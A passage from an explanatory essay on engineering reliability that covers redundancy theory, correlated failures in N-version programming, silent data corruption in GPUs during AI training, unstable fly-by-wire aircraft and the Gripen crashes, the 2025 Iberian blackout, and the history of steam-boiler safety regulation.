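Kuhn largely credited such alternatives for the US telephone network's availability of more than 99.999%. Switches automatically routed calls around failed parts of the network, operators monitored the switches day and night, and about half of each switch's software was for detecting and correcting errors.

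These defences could fail too. Of the 44 software outages that Kuhn counted, 31 happened while the software was in recovery mode. In AT&T's nationwide collapse of 1990, a malfunction spread from one switching centre to the next. According to *All Circuits are Busy Now*, almost half of the calls placed through AT&T during a nine-hour period failed. Kuhn traced the collapse to the way the systems tried to keep their information about a single failed switch consistent.

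## Can theory make a reliable machine out of unreliable parts?

Two papers published in 1956 proved that a designer can build a reliable machine from unreliable parts if the parts fail independently and there are enough of them. The papers dealt directly with how often a machine does the wrong thing, unlike the theories of feedback and channel capacity. But duplicate parts often fail together, and even a small shared cause of failure can cancel most of the benefit of duplication.

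### Four poor relays in place of one

A relay is a switch operated by an electromagnet. It can stay open when it should close, or close when it should stay open. *Reliable circuits using less reliable relays* (Moore and Shannon, 1956) treats both errors as random. *Brick-wall lattice paths and applications* (2018) summarises the model as a network in which each contact is closed with the same probability p, independently of the others.

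Two contacts in series protect against false closure, because current flows only if both close, but they are more likely than a single contact to stay open when they should close. Two contacts in parallel reduce failures to close but make false closure more likely. Moore and Shannon combined the two arrangements, for example by using two parallel branches, each with two contacts in series. The four contacts must belong to separate relays, since contacts on one magnet would tend to fail together.

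Suppose each contact has a 1% chance of closing when it should be open, and the same chance of staying open when it should be closed. When the network should be open, a branch closes only if both its contacts fail, and the chance of that is 0.01², or 0.01%. Either of the two branches can close the network, so it closes falsely about 0.02% of the time. When the network should be closed, a branch stays open if either contact fails, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. The network fails only if both branches stay open, and the chance of that is 0.0199², or about 0.04%.

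Four relays therefore make false closures 50 times rarer and failures to close 25 times rarer. Replacing each contact with its own four-contact network brings the total to 16 relays. The circuit then closes falsely about once in 12.5 million uses and fails to close about once in 1.6 million.

If each relay closes with probability p, the four-contact network closes with probability 2p² − p⁴, which is larger than p when p is above 0.618 and smaller when p is below it. The network is therefore more reliable than a single relay if the relay closes with probability above 0.618 when it should and below 0.618 when it shouldn't. Moore and Shannon showed that with other arrangements and enough relays, a circuit can be as reliable as desired even if the magnet only slightly changes each relay's chance of closing.

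### Who checks the voter?

In 1952, the mathematician John von Neumann lectured on a harder problem, in which every part of a computer can err, including the parts that correct errors. He published the lectures in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*.

An obvious remedy is to run three copies of a machine and take a majority vote. If each copy is wrong with probability η, at least two are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. For an η of 1%, that is 0.03%, as for a bit sent three times. But the voter consists of the same poor parts as everything else. Shannon (1958), in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, compared this to asking who will watch the watchman. If the voter errs with probability ε, the chance of error after the vote is

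ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

The machine can also vote again after every step. If ε is below one sixth, the chance of error then settles slightly above ε, for example at 1.03% when ε is 1%. If ε is one sixth or more, the votes add errors as fast as they remove them, and the output eventually becomes no better than a coin toss.

That calculation covers only the favourable case in which all three inputs to a vote should agree. For an arbitrary machine, von Neumann's proof required ε to be below 0.73%, and the final error was about four times ε. The number of parts tripled with each step in the longest chain of operations. A calculation 160 steps long would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ times as many parts, a factor he compared to the number of electrons in the universe.

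His second method, multiplexing, replaces each wire with a bundle of N wires. A bundle means "yes" if at least 93% of its wires are on and "no" if at most 7% are. Anything in between counts as a malfunction. After each operation, a restoring stage shuffles the wires and combines them in small groups, which pushes the bundle back towards all on or all off. No single part produces the answer, so the final error can be far smaller than ε.

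Multiplexing works if each part errs less than 1.07% of the time. The table gives von Neumann's results for parts that err 0.5% of the time, as the editor of a 2010 version of the lectures recalculated them.

| Wires in each bundle | Chance that one operation malfunctions |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3% |
| 5,000 | 6 in a million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10 billion |
| 20,000 | 9 in 10 billion billion |

Von Neumann applied this to a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each operating 200,000 times a second. If the tubes erred 0.5% of the time, the unprotected machine would make 2.5 million errors a second. To cut that to one error in eight hours, the designer would need bundles of about 14,000 wires. The method uses about three parts for each wire, so the 2,500 tubes would become roughly 105 million. Von Neumann called this impractical with the technology of the time.

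Computing with noisy parts is harder than communicating over a noisy channel. Under Shannon's coding theorem, reliable communication needs only a fixed proportion of extra symbols, but the theorem assumes that the encoder and decoder make no mistakes. Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis proved in *On a Lower Bound for the Redundancy of Reliable Networks* that when logic gates are noisy, the proportion of extra gates must grow with the size of the problem for some problems. For example, to determine whether a list of bits contains an odd number of ones, the proportion must grow with the logarithm of the list's length.

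Shannon noted in 1958 that computer makers mostly avoided the problem by using very good parts. When they did use redundancy, three copies of a fairly reliable unit and a voter were often enough. Lyons and Vanderkulk analysed this arrangement, called triple-modular redundancy, in 1962 and traced it to von Neumann.

Three copies are better than one for short missions but not for long ones. Suppose each copy has a mean life of 10,000 hours, the voter is perfect and nobody makes repairs. Using three copies instead of one reduces the chance of failure within 100 hours from 1% to 0.03%. But it also reduces the mean time to failure from 10,000 hours to about 8,300, because the system stops working when the second copy fails.

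### When copies fail together

All these calculations assume that the parts fail independently, but a hot room or a faulty power supply can affect every copy at once. Von Neumann also made what he called "an unrealistic assumption", that each part errs at a constant rate whatever its inputs, history or surroundings.

The next table shows how much this matters, in system failures per million uses. Each copy fails once in 1,000 uses, and some of those failures have a shared cause that disables all the copies.

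| Share of a copy's failures with a shared cause | One copy | Three copies with a vote | Five copies with a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 3 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 13 | 10 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 102 | 100 |

If only 1% of each copy's failures have a shared cause, those failures account for more than three-quarters of the failures of a three-copy system. Adding two more copies then barely helps, although it would make system failures 300 times rarer if the copies failed independently. The designer would gain more by finding and removing the shared cause.

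Software is especially prone to this. Every copy of a program contains the same mistakes, so a vote among copies can't correct them. To solve this, engineers proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification and the computer takes a majority vote among their outputs.

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already undergone several million tests.

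Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened in only about 126 cases. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that when three points lie on a straight line, the reference point can be at the end or in the middle. The specification was clear on these points, and students at both universities made the same mistakes.

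Voting would still have helped. We can calculate from the published counts that, on average, at least two of three randomly picked programs would be wrong in about 37 cases per million, compared with about 700 for a single program. That is a 19-fold improvement, but it would have been more than 600-fold if the programs had failed independently.

Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result might not extend to other applications, and that it did not make N-version programming useless. Some of the method's supporters attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating what it had done in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The subjects were students and the programs were short, so the size of the effect could well differ in industry. The experiment is still good evidence against assuming that versions fail independently.

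Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that designers of very reliable systems can't settle the matter by testing either. The difficulty is the same as with the transatlantic cable. To be 90% confident that shared failures happen less than once in a billion hours, engineers would need 2.3 billion hours of testing without one, or about 260,000 years on a single system.

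The question has become practical again because large language models have made programs much cheaper to write. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have started experimenting with generating many versions of a program from one specification. Versions written by the same model may well share mistakes too.

### Error-correcting memory

Computer memory needs much less redundancy. A common scheme, an extension of Hamming's codes, adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data. It corrects any single flipped bit among the 72 and detects any two. This takes 12.5% more memory, whereas keeping three copies would take 200% more.

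If each bit independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of flipping between checks, two flips in the same group would be about 28 million times rarer than one. Independence matters here too, because a faulty memory chip that supplies several bits of a group can corrupt them together.

The code works because memory should return exactly what went in, so any change is an error. A processor, however, is supposed to change its data. If it adds 2 and 2 and gets 5, the memory calculates valid check bits for 5 and stores the wrong answer without a warning. Engineers call such undetected errors silent data corruption.

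### Processors that silently give wrong answers

Large data-centre operators have found that chips silently corrupt data more often than chip makers' targets would suggest. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 5,000 chips per million in Google's machines had manufacturing defects that factory tests missed, compared with an industry expectation of 100 to 500. About 1,000 per million silently corrupted data, with rates ranging from 318 to 1,857 across 11 types of machine. At that average, about ten chips in a cluster of 10,000 would silently corrupt data over the cluster's lifetime unless someone removed them.

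In Google's tests, the median faulty processor produced a wrong output about once in 1,200 hours (50 days) of checking, which makes the fault hard to find. For one widely used type of server, tests before the machines entered service found only 12% of the defective ones. Later tests found 29%, investigations of suspicious events found 49%, and checks built into users' own software found the remaining 10%.

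Training a large AI model exposes these faults because thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) work on one calculation for weeks. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents of silent corruption in 35 million GPU-hours of monitored training at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. The researchers traced the incidents to 13 GPUs, and only three of the incidents caused a visible failure. At that average rate, a job with 10,000 GPUs would have one incident about every eight days, though incidents became rarer as engineers removed the faulty GPUs.

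Error-correcting memory offers little protection against such faults. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance and found that memory was not the source of the corruption and that its error counts did not correlate with wrong answers. Lei and colleagues did find one case in which the correction system missed a single flipped bit in memory. They found no corruption from the links between GPUs, probably because those links have several layers of error checks, while arithmetic has few.

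Faults in arithmetic also don't produce the kind of errors that simple codes correct. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent faults in a data-centre GPU. Fewer than 40% of the resulting bit-flip events affected just one bit. Only about 1% of the corrupted results were infinities or other easily spotted invalid values.

The operators disagree about the cause. Mitra and colleagues blame manufacturing defects, including some that get worse early in a chip's life, rather than ordinary aging. Zheng and colleagues blame wear from sustained heavy use, since 40% of their cases appeared around a year after installation. If Zheng and colleagues are right, even perfect factory tests would miss many future faults.

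Running every calculation two or three times would catch most of these errors, and some safety-critical systems do so. Mitra and colleagues explain that this uses too much energy, time and chip area for ordinary computing. A company that ran everything twice would get half as much work from its chips. Most operators therefore run calculations once and look for bad chips. Meta (2025) tests its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days, runs much shorter tests alongside normal work, and looks for unusual patterns of software errors that point to a particular processor core.

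Tests can miss a fault that appears only with certain data. Lei and colleagues ran the manufacturer's diagnostics on eight GPUs known to be faulty and caught two. All eight had passed earlier screening, so the sample was biased toward faults that are hard to detect.

Their own system checks the training calculations as they happen. Most of the work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, or matrices. If A and B are matrices and 1 is a column of ones, then

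(AB)1 = A(B1)

The left side adds up each row of the finished product. The right side gives the same totals with far less computation. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the full product takes a billion multiplications, while the check takes only a million, plus some additions. Rounding causes small mismatches, so the system repeats a suspicious calculation before reporting a fault. Training already performs some calculations twice to save memory, and the system also compares those two results.

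This selective redundancy slowed training by only 0.86%, partly because the system checked just a sample of the matrix calculations. Other methods later detected one more faulty GPU, which had corrupted a part of the model that the system didn't cover.

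## Did control theory lead engineers to build riskier machines?

Feedback improved machines that already worked, such as telephone amplifiers, but it also let engineers build machines that can't work without it. Some fighter aircraft are so unstable that no pilot could fly them for long by hand. They can crash if the control system fails, or if a flight goes beyond what the system's designers assumed, as happened to two early Gripens. But airliners with electronic controls have a better accident record than any earlier generation of airliners. The theory made riskier machines possible, but engineers accepted much more of that risk in fighters than in airliners.

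### Aircraft that need constant correction

Whether an aircraft is stable depends on where its lift acts. When a gust raises the nose, lift increases. This extra lift pushes the nose back down if it acts behind the centre of gravity, but raises the nose further if it acts ahead of it.

In the 1989 lecture *Respect the Unstable*, later published with notes (Stein, 2003), Gunter Stein explained why designers might want a less stable aircraft. A stable aircraft needs a tail that pushes downwards to keep it balanced, which works against the wings' lift and adds weight. A less stable aircraft wastes less lift and can respond faster to the pilot.

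The X-29, an American research aircraft with forward-swept wings, was an extreme case. Its designers wanted it to be slightly unstable at supersonic speeds, but lift acts further forward at lower speeds, which made the aircraft severely unstable when it flew slower. At worst, a disturbance grew as exp(6t), with t in seconds, doubling about every 0.12 seconds. Stein compared flying the X-29 by hand to balancing a one-foot stick.

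Fuselage bending and limited computer speed kept the controls from responding predictably above about 40 radians per second. That limit was less than seven times the instability's growth rate of 6 per second, and Stein recommended a factor of at least ten. Using Bode's sensitivity integral, Stein calculated that a realistic design within these limits would have a phase margin of at most 35 degrees. The military specification required 45 degrees, and the aircraft flew only because officials relaxed the requirement.

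Instability also meant that the aircraft would be lost if its electronics stopped working. Stein estimated that even the best electronic equipment failed once in 1,000 to 10,000 hours. The X-29 therefore had three digital channels that voted, and three simpler analogue backups in case a design error disabled all the digital channels at once.

The X-29 completed 374 test flights without incident. This is a good record for a research aircraft but limited evidence of safety. By the calculation used earlier for submarine cable parts, the record shows with 90% confidence only that the accident rate was below about one in 160 flights.

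### A guarantee that covers only small disturbances

No controller can stabilise an unstable aircraft against every disturbance, because the control surfaces can only push so hard. In a simple model, a disturbance of size x grows at a rate px on its own, and the controls can reduce it at a rate u that is never more than U:

dx/dt = px − u

If x is larger than U/p, then px is larger than U and the disturbance grows whatever the controller does. Doubling p halves the largest disturbance the aircraft can recover from.

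Control surfaces also have a maximum speed. To swing a degrees either side of centre at a frequency of ω radians per second, a surface has to reach a speed of aω degrees per second. Suppose its limit is 50 degrees per second and the controller commands one full back-and-forth swing every two seconds. The surface can keep up with a swing of 10 degrees each way, which needs 31 degrees per second, but it falls behind if the swing is 20 degrees each way, which needs 63.

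Nyquist's test holds only for linear loops. An aircraft's control loop can therefore pass it for small movements and still become unstable when a large movement reaches the actuators' speed limit, which adds lag.

An aircraft can change abruptly from handling well to oscillating. *Varieties of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Experience* describes a test of a backup control system for the F-14 fighter that cut the maximum speed of the tail surfaces from 35 to 10 degrees per second. The team knew this could cause trouble during mid-air refuelling, so the pilot approached the tanker in stages. The aircraft handled very well to within about five feet of the refuelling basket. At contact it began to oscillate so violently that it ended up above the tanker's tail, banked at 90 degrees. In a later test that went wrong in a similar way, recordings showed that the pilot's stick movements had tripled in the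 last seconds before contact. Approaching in stages had not revealed the problem because the pilot flew differently at the end.

### The two Gripen crashes

The Saab JAS 39 Gripen, a Swedish fighter, was about half as unstable as the X-29. A prototype crashed on landing in February 1989, during one of its first test flights. Stein's notes attribute the crash to unstable oscillations in which the actuators that move the control surfaces reached their limits. Saab redesigned the control software, but another Gripen, flown by the same pilot, crashed in August 1993 during a display over central Stockholm.

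*Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), from Sweden's accident investigation board (SHK), describes the second crash. The pilot was coming out of a slow left turn and moved the stick right to level the wings, about as far as in rehearsal. But an automatic trim function had switched off because the nose was too high relative to the airflow, so the pilot was already holding the stick two degrees to the right. This time the stick reached its limit, and the aircraft rolled much faster than in rehearsal.

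The control surfaces were soon moving at their maximum speed and falling behind the pilot's corrections. The delay made the swings worse, and within about 2.5 seconds the pitching was out of control. The aircraft stalled too low to recover. The pilot ejected unhurt, but about 15 people reported injuries, and one woman spent around three weeks in hospital with burns.

According to National Academies Press, the effective delay between the stick and the aircraft's pitch response rose from less than 0.1 seconds to about 0.8. In an oscillation that repeats every two seconds, delays of 0.1 and 0.8 seconds are lags of 18 and 144 degrees. *Rate limiters with phase compensation in JAS 39 Gripen* (Rundqwist, Stahl-Gunnarsson and Enhagen, 1997) reports that the Gripen's control system typically had a phase margin of 45 degrees. The automatic stabilisation used the same control surfaces as the pilot,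 so its corrections were late too.

The design relied on the control surfaces keeping up with their commands, and in both crashes they didn't. The 1993 crash also depended on an assumption about how pilots would fly. Saab had already found that this version of the software could let the aircraft stall, but judged the margin sufficient because pilots wouldn't normally fly in a way that caused it, so the pilots' manual didn't mention the problem. SHK considered the judgement reasonable but thought the problem should have prompted a deeper analysis, since Saab's simulations of landings had shown how badly the aircraft handled when its control surfaces reached their maximum speed.

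Apart from one faulty display, the aircraft had worked as designed. The flaw was in the design, which every Gripen shared, so more reliable parts or more copies of the same software wouldn't have helped.

Saab responded with more control engineering. FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, reported that the new software had 11 filters, which limited the effect of stick movements as the control surfaces approached their maximum speed. Stein called the redesign successful.

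Other designers also relied on people to stay within the conditions they had analysed. The YF-22, an American fighter prototype, could steer by swivelling its engine nozzles. Its designers hadn't analysed nozzle steering for low, slow flight, so test procedures required crews to switch it off near the ground. In April 1992 the test team left it on. The aircraft began to pitch up and down at about 40 feet and hit the runway.

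Stein's most serious example was the Chernobyl reactor, which was unstable at low power because extra steam in its tubes strengthened the nuclear reaction and so produced more steam. Operating rules set a minimum power of 700 megawatts, but no reliable hardware enforced them. In April 1986 the operators ran the reactor at 200 megawatts and switched off some of the automatic shutdown circuits. When the power began to rise, the control rods went in at their maximum speed and couldn't stop it. Later investigations also blamed the rods' design, which could briefly strengthen the reaction as they entered. Control theory hadn't encouraged anyone to make this reactor unstable, and the designers could have used it to see how dangerous it was to rely on written rules.

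SHK noted that oscillations of this kind also occur with mechanical controls, so modern control systems are not to blame for all of them. Saab had 15 such incidents while testing an older fighter, the J 35, in 1960. But AGARD, NATO's aerospace research advisory group, argued that the power and responsiveness of modern control systems made them susceptible to delays and rate limits. The Gripen's problems support that view, because its stabilisation and its pilot were competing for the same control surfaces.

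### Electronic controls in airliners

Fly-by-wire aircraft send the pilot's commands to the control surfaces electronically instead of through cables and rods. The Airbus A320 brought this to a new generation of airliners in 1988. Its computers also reject commands that would take the aircraft outside safe limits, such as raising the nose so far that the aircraft stalls.

Airbus's *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) gives accident rates for four generations of jets. A hull loss is an accident that destroys an aircraft or damages it too badly to be worth repairing.

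| Generation | Introduced from | Fatal accidents per million flights | Hull losses per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early jets | 1952 | 2.45 | 4.48 |
| Better autopilots | 1964 | 1.11 | 3.24 |
| Electronic displays and navigation | 1980 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| Fly-by-wire | 1988 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

These are ten-year averages. The first generation's ends around the early 1980s and the second's around the late 2000s, when few of those aircraft were still flying, while the others run to 2025. Much else improved in the meantime, and Airbus also credits regulation, better training, better teamwork among crews, and airlines that looked for hazards before they caused accidents.

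The largest improvement in safety came with the third generation of airliners, before fly-by-wire. Airbus attributes much of it to navigation displays and terrain warnings, which helped cut by 87% the rate of fatal crashes in which pilots flew a plane they still controlled into the ground.

Comparing the last two generations is fairer, because both figures cover the same ten years. The fly-by-wire aircraft had 0.10 fewer fatal accidents per million flights. Loss of control in flight accounts for 0.06 of that difference, since it caused no fatal accidents among fly-by-wire aircraft in those years. The automatic limits should prevent this type of accident, so fly-by-wire probably explains some of the difference. But airlines with newer aircraft may also have better training and maintenance.

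Airbus has an interest in the result, since its aircraft made 79% of the fly-by-wire generation's flights in 2025. It also puts the Boeing 737 MAX in the third generation, which adds the crashes of 2018 and 2019 to that generation's rate. In those crashes, an automatic system repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. Because investigators hadn't determined its cause, the figures leave out the June 2025 crash of a Boeing 787, which killed 260 people. Including it would raise the fly-by-wire rate by roughly 0.01, which wouldn't change the order.

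Fly-by-wire airliners have also oscillated. During a 1994 test flight, a Boeing 777 pitched up and down after touching down, though the first five test pilots had landed it without difficulty. Boeing changed the software before the aircraft entered service. In 1995, an A320 approaching Washington in gusty wind rolled from side to side for 30 seconds, reaching about 15 degrees each way. The crew broke off the approach and later landed safely.

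Airliner designers had avoided the fighters' main risk. The A320 is stable without its computers, and Stein noted that if the electronic controls failed in cruise, the crew could keep flying and land with a mechanical backup. A complete failure just before touchdown could still be catastrophic. The good safety record of airliners therefore supports electronic control of stable aircraft but is weak evidence about the safety of unstable ones.

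Airlines also used part of the improvement to fly more, going from about 23 million flights in 2005 to 35 million in 2025. The accident rate fell faster than traffic grew, so the number of fatal accidents still dropped from about nine to three, although it varies a lot from year to year.

### Robust yet fragile

John Doyle, who had shown that LQG control has no guaranteed margins, and the physicist Jean Carlson generalized the worry in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (1999). They argued that systems designed to perform well under expected disturbances become very sensitive to unexpected ones and to design flaws, and called such systems "robust yet fragile".

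Their main example was a forest in which a manager leaves gaps between the trees as firebreaks. The best design puts more firebreaks where sparks are common. It yields more timber than a random layout, but a fire that starts in an unexpected place can burn a large area.

A made-up example shows the tradeoff. Suppose 100 fires start in the northern half of a forest for every one in the southern half, and the number of acres each fire burns is 100 divided by the miles of firebreak in its half. A manager with 11 miles of firebreak loses the fewest acres by putting 10 miles in the north and one in the south.

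| Where 101 fires start | Tuned: 10 miles north, 1 south | Even: 5.5 miles in each half |
|---|---|---|
| 100 north, 1 south | 1,100 acres | 1,836 acres |
| Half in each | 5,555 acres | 1,836 acres |

The tuned design loses 40% less if the forecast is right and three times as much if fires become equally common in both halves.

The mathematics of such models is sound, and a similar tradeoff in feedback loops follows from Bode's integral. Showing that this tradeoff explains real disasters is harder. Carlson and Doyle's models predict many small failures and a few enormous ones, which resembles the record of real forest fires and power cuts, but models of systems that nobody designed can produce the same pattern.

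Fragility also depends on what the designer tries to achieve. In *Optimal Design, Robustness, and Risk Aversion* (2002), Newman, Girvan and Farmer changed the forest model so that the manager gave extra weight to very large losses. The best design then made disastrous fires far less likely. Airliners also show that more sophisticated control need not make a system more dangerous, since their accident rates fell as their controls became more complex. The thesis is most useful as a reason to ask which disturbances a designer left out.

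### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. The trade publication Digital Substation reports that the collapse took about 90 seconds and that restoring supply took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

The official investigation by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, found many interacting causes, including oscillations, gaps in the control of voltage and reactive power, and generators that rapidly cut their output or disconnected. Reactive power flows back and forth between equipment and the grid, and operators use it to raise or lower the voltage. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *Final blackout report by European operators confirms event was caused by multiple factors*, the result was a rapid rise in voltage and a cascade of disconnections.

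Two parts of this sequence fit Carlson and Doyle's thesis. First, generators disconnect when the voltage gets too high, to protect equipment. But when a generator that has been absorbing reactive power disconnects, the voltage rises further and may trip others. Second, according to an earlier official report from October 2025, operators had taken measures that reduced the oscillations but also raised the voltage.

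The thesis doesn't explain the whole blackout. It concerns systems that designers have tuned closely to the disturbances they expect, whereas the investigators found gaps in voltage control and differing regulation practices. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026) quotes ENTSO-E's president as blaming voltage control instead of renewable energy. ENTSO-E represents grid operators, who might prefer some explanations to others, but the panel of 49 also included regulators, and experts from two unaffected operators chaired it. By the panel's account, Spain's grid mainly needed more and better feedback control of its voltage.

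## How did engineering theory become a safety requirement?

A designer who gains a safety margin from better theory can still give it up for better performance. Governments and customers have sometimes prevented this by requiring the margin. They did so for steam boilers long before aircraft, and at first with very little theory. Better metal, better workmanship and compulsory tests explain more of the fall in boiler explosions than thermodynamics does, although AI researchers now cite steam engines as a technology that became safe once scientists understood it.

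### The steam-engine comparison

In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, a talk on the theory of deep learning, Hoogland (2025) compares today's AI developers to the engine builders of the early 1800s. Those builders, Hoogland says, improved steam engines by tinkering and raised the pressure without understanding the danger. In 1817 a steamboat's boiler exploded at Norwich, and Parliament set up a committee. According to Hoogland, the committee made practical recommendations and "theoretical requests" for long-term research. Thermodynamics and theories of how materials suddenly break later provided that theory.

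The comparison between steam engines and software is older than deep learning. Leveson (1994) used it in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* to discuss the risks of putting computers in charge of dangerous machines.

### What Parliament recommended in 1817

MPs already disagreed about the cause of the Norwich explosion when they appointed the committee, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. One blamed the cast iron in the boiler, while two others blamed the safety valve, which should have released the steam before the pressure became dangerous. The committee found both at fault. One end of the boiler, originally wrought iron, had been replaced with cast iron, and the valve had been overloaded.

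Partington, in *An historical and descriptive account of the steam engine*, reprinted the committee's report, which contains no request for research. The committee called the means of prevention "simple and easy" and proposed these rules for passenger steamboats:

- Owners must register each boat and use boilers of wrought iron or copper.
- A skilled inspector must test each boiler and certify its strength.
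- Each boiler must have two safety valves, one of them out of the engineman's reach.
- The valves must open at no more than a third of the pressure used in the test, and no more than a sixth of the pressure the boiler should withstand by calculation.
- Anyone who adds weight to a valve must pay a penalty.

The fourth rule sets a numerical safety margin. If a boiler passed a test at 150 pounds per square inch and had a calculated strength of 240, the two limits would be 50 and 40, so the valves would have to open at the lower limit, 40.

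Hoogland is right that people already knew why high pressure was valuable. John Taylor, an engineer, told the committee that an average Cornish mine engine could raise 20 million pounds of water by one foot on a bushel of coal, while the best high-pressure engines could raise more than 43 million. Three of the largest Cornish mines asked Parliament not to restrict high-pressure engines, and the committee didn't restrict them.

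The witnesses also knew that a pressure test could mislead. Taylor had built a boiler that passed a test at 100 pounds per square inch and normally ran at about 40. One day it broke at less than 20 because the heat had expanded the cast iron unevenly, an effect that a cold-water test doesn't reproduce. Another engineer, Timothy Bramah, warned that too severe a test could weaken a boiler.

The rules never took effect. Hansard records that the Commons gave the bill two readings in July 1817 and then postponed it for three months. Bartrip writes in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* that the proposal for inspections failed because the government had no engineers to carry them out.

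### Britain without compulsory inspection

Bartrip's figures show that recorded boiler explosions in Britain rose from 13 in the 1820s to 483 in the 1860s, and deaths from 28 to 710. Much of the increase came from better records and the growing number of boilers. But between about 1840 and 1869, deaths rose faster than the total horsepower of stationary engines.

By then, engineers had a fair idea of what went wrong. Marten, in *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* (1872), listed 1,046 explosions and assigned a cause to 649 of them:

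| Cause | Explosions |
|---|---|
| Wear, corrosion or deteriorated plates | 145 |
| Excess pressure, often from a blocked or overloaded valve | 137 |
| Faulty construction or neglected repairs | 125 |
| Collapse of internal tubes, usually because they were too weak | 119 |
| Low water, deposits or a badly placed fire | 114 |
| Outside causes such as lightning | 9 |

Marten, chief engineer of a boiler insurance company, warned that many of the assigned causes were probably wrong. Still, the remedy for most of them would be stronger boilers or more careful owners. Some people preferred more exotic explanations, and as late as 1866 a jury decided that the steam in a boiler had split into explosive gases. The real cause seems to have been a weak spot around the manhole.

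In 1855, manufacturers in Manchester founded an association to inspect boilers, partly to keep the government from doing so. Insurance companies soon offered inspections too. But membership was voluntary, and by one estimate fewer than 20,000 of at least 100,000 boilers were under independent inspection in 1870. An insurer that found a dangerous boiler could refuse to renew the policy, but it couldn't make the owner stop using the boiler. The chairman of one insurance company knew of owners who had kept using theirs, sometimes with disastrous results.

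Deaths nevertheless began to fall around 1870. They averaged 71 a year in the 1860s and 41 a year from 1878 to 1885, while the number of boilers in use grew rapidly. Parliament still hadn't made inspection compulsory for ordinary factory boilers. The Boiler Explosions Act of 1882 only required owners to report explosions and let officials investigate them.

Bartrip finds the decline hard to explain but suggests several causes. From 1865, boilermakers began to replace wrought iron with stronger mild steel, and in the 1870s they adopted drilled holes and machine riveting. Private inspection, better medical care and an 1880 law on employers' liability may also have helped. The laws of 1880 and 1882 came too late to have started the decline, so better materials and construction are the most likely explanation.

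### Two American laws

American steamboats provide better evidence about rules, because Congress passed a weak law in 1838 and a much stronger one in 1852. In the draft economic history paper *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994) compared explosions on the western rivers with the distance passengers and crew travelled.

The 1838 law required inspections twice a year but gave inspectors no criteria. Owners paid them five dollars per inspection, their only income from the work. Many inspections were superficial or fraudulent, and Langlois and colleagues found no measurable effect on safety.

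Under the 1852 law, the government paid the inspectors. They had to test each passenger boat's boilers every year with water at one and a half times the working pressure, which could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch. They could order changes at any time, and they licensed engineers and pilots. Each boat also needed a safety valve in a locked case, as the British committee had proposed 35 years earlier.

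The next table combines the yearly figures of Langlois and colleagues into three periods. A person-mile is one person travelling one mile.

| Period | Explosions per year | Deaths per year | Explosions per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–1829 | 3.4 | 18 | 38 |
| 1847–1851 | 13.6 | 163 | 8.7 |
| 1853–1860 | 5.9 | 72 | 2.3 |

Before the 1852 law, travel became much safer per mile, but people travelled so much more that the number of explosions quadrupled. Explosions fell by more than half after the law, even though travel kept growing.

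Some of that fall would have happened anyway. Langlois and colleagues estimated the earlier trend and allowed for the age of the boats and for crowding. Their result implies that explosions per person-mile were about 65% lower after 1852 than they would otherwise have been. They attribute this mainly to the pressure tests.

The estimate is uncertain because it uses only eight years of data after the law, and because better pumps, water gauges and boiler ends had spread just before 1852. A model that placed the change in 1854 or 1856 also showed a drop, though with weaker statistical support. The contrast between the two laws is still informative, because both required inspections but only the later one gave inspectors a definite test and the power to act on the result.

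Research may also have helped, and this is the best support for Hoogland's argument. In the 1830s the federal government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to study boiler explosions, and the institute's researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry. They disproved the theory that water in a boiler splits into explosive gases. They also showed that a boiler can burst without a sudden rise in pressure, and that spraying water into very hot steam lowers the pressure instead of raising it.

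Langlois and colleagues suggest that this research may have improved safety more than the regulations did, but their statistics don't test the idea. The institute printed only 500 separate copies of its report, and few people on the rivers knew of it. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents published long extracts in a report with a print run of 10,000. The stronger law followed three years later, so it's hard to separate its effects from those of the extracts. In any case, the research consisted of experiments on boilers, and it came before physicists set out the laws of thermodynamics around 1850.

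### The boiler code

Factory boilers in the United States remained dangerous for much longer. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), counts 159 American boiler explosions in 1880, the year ASME was founded.

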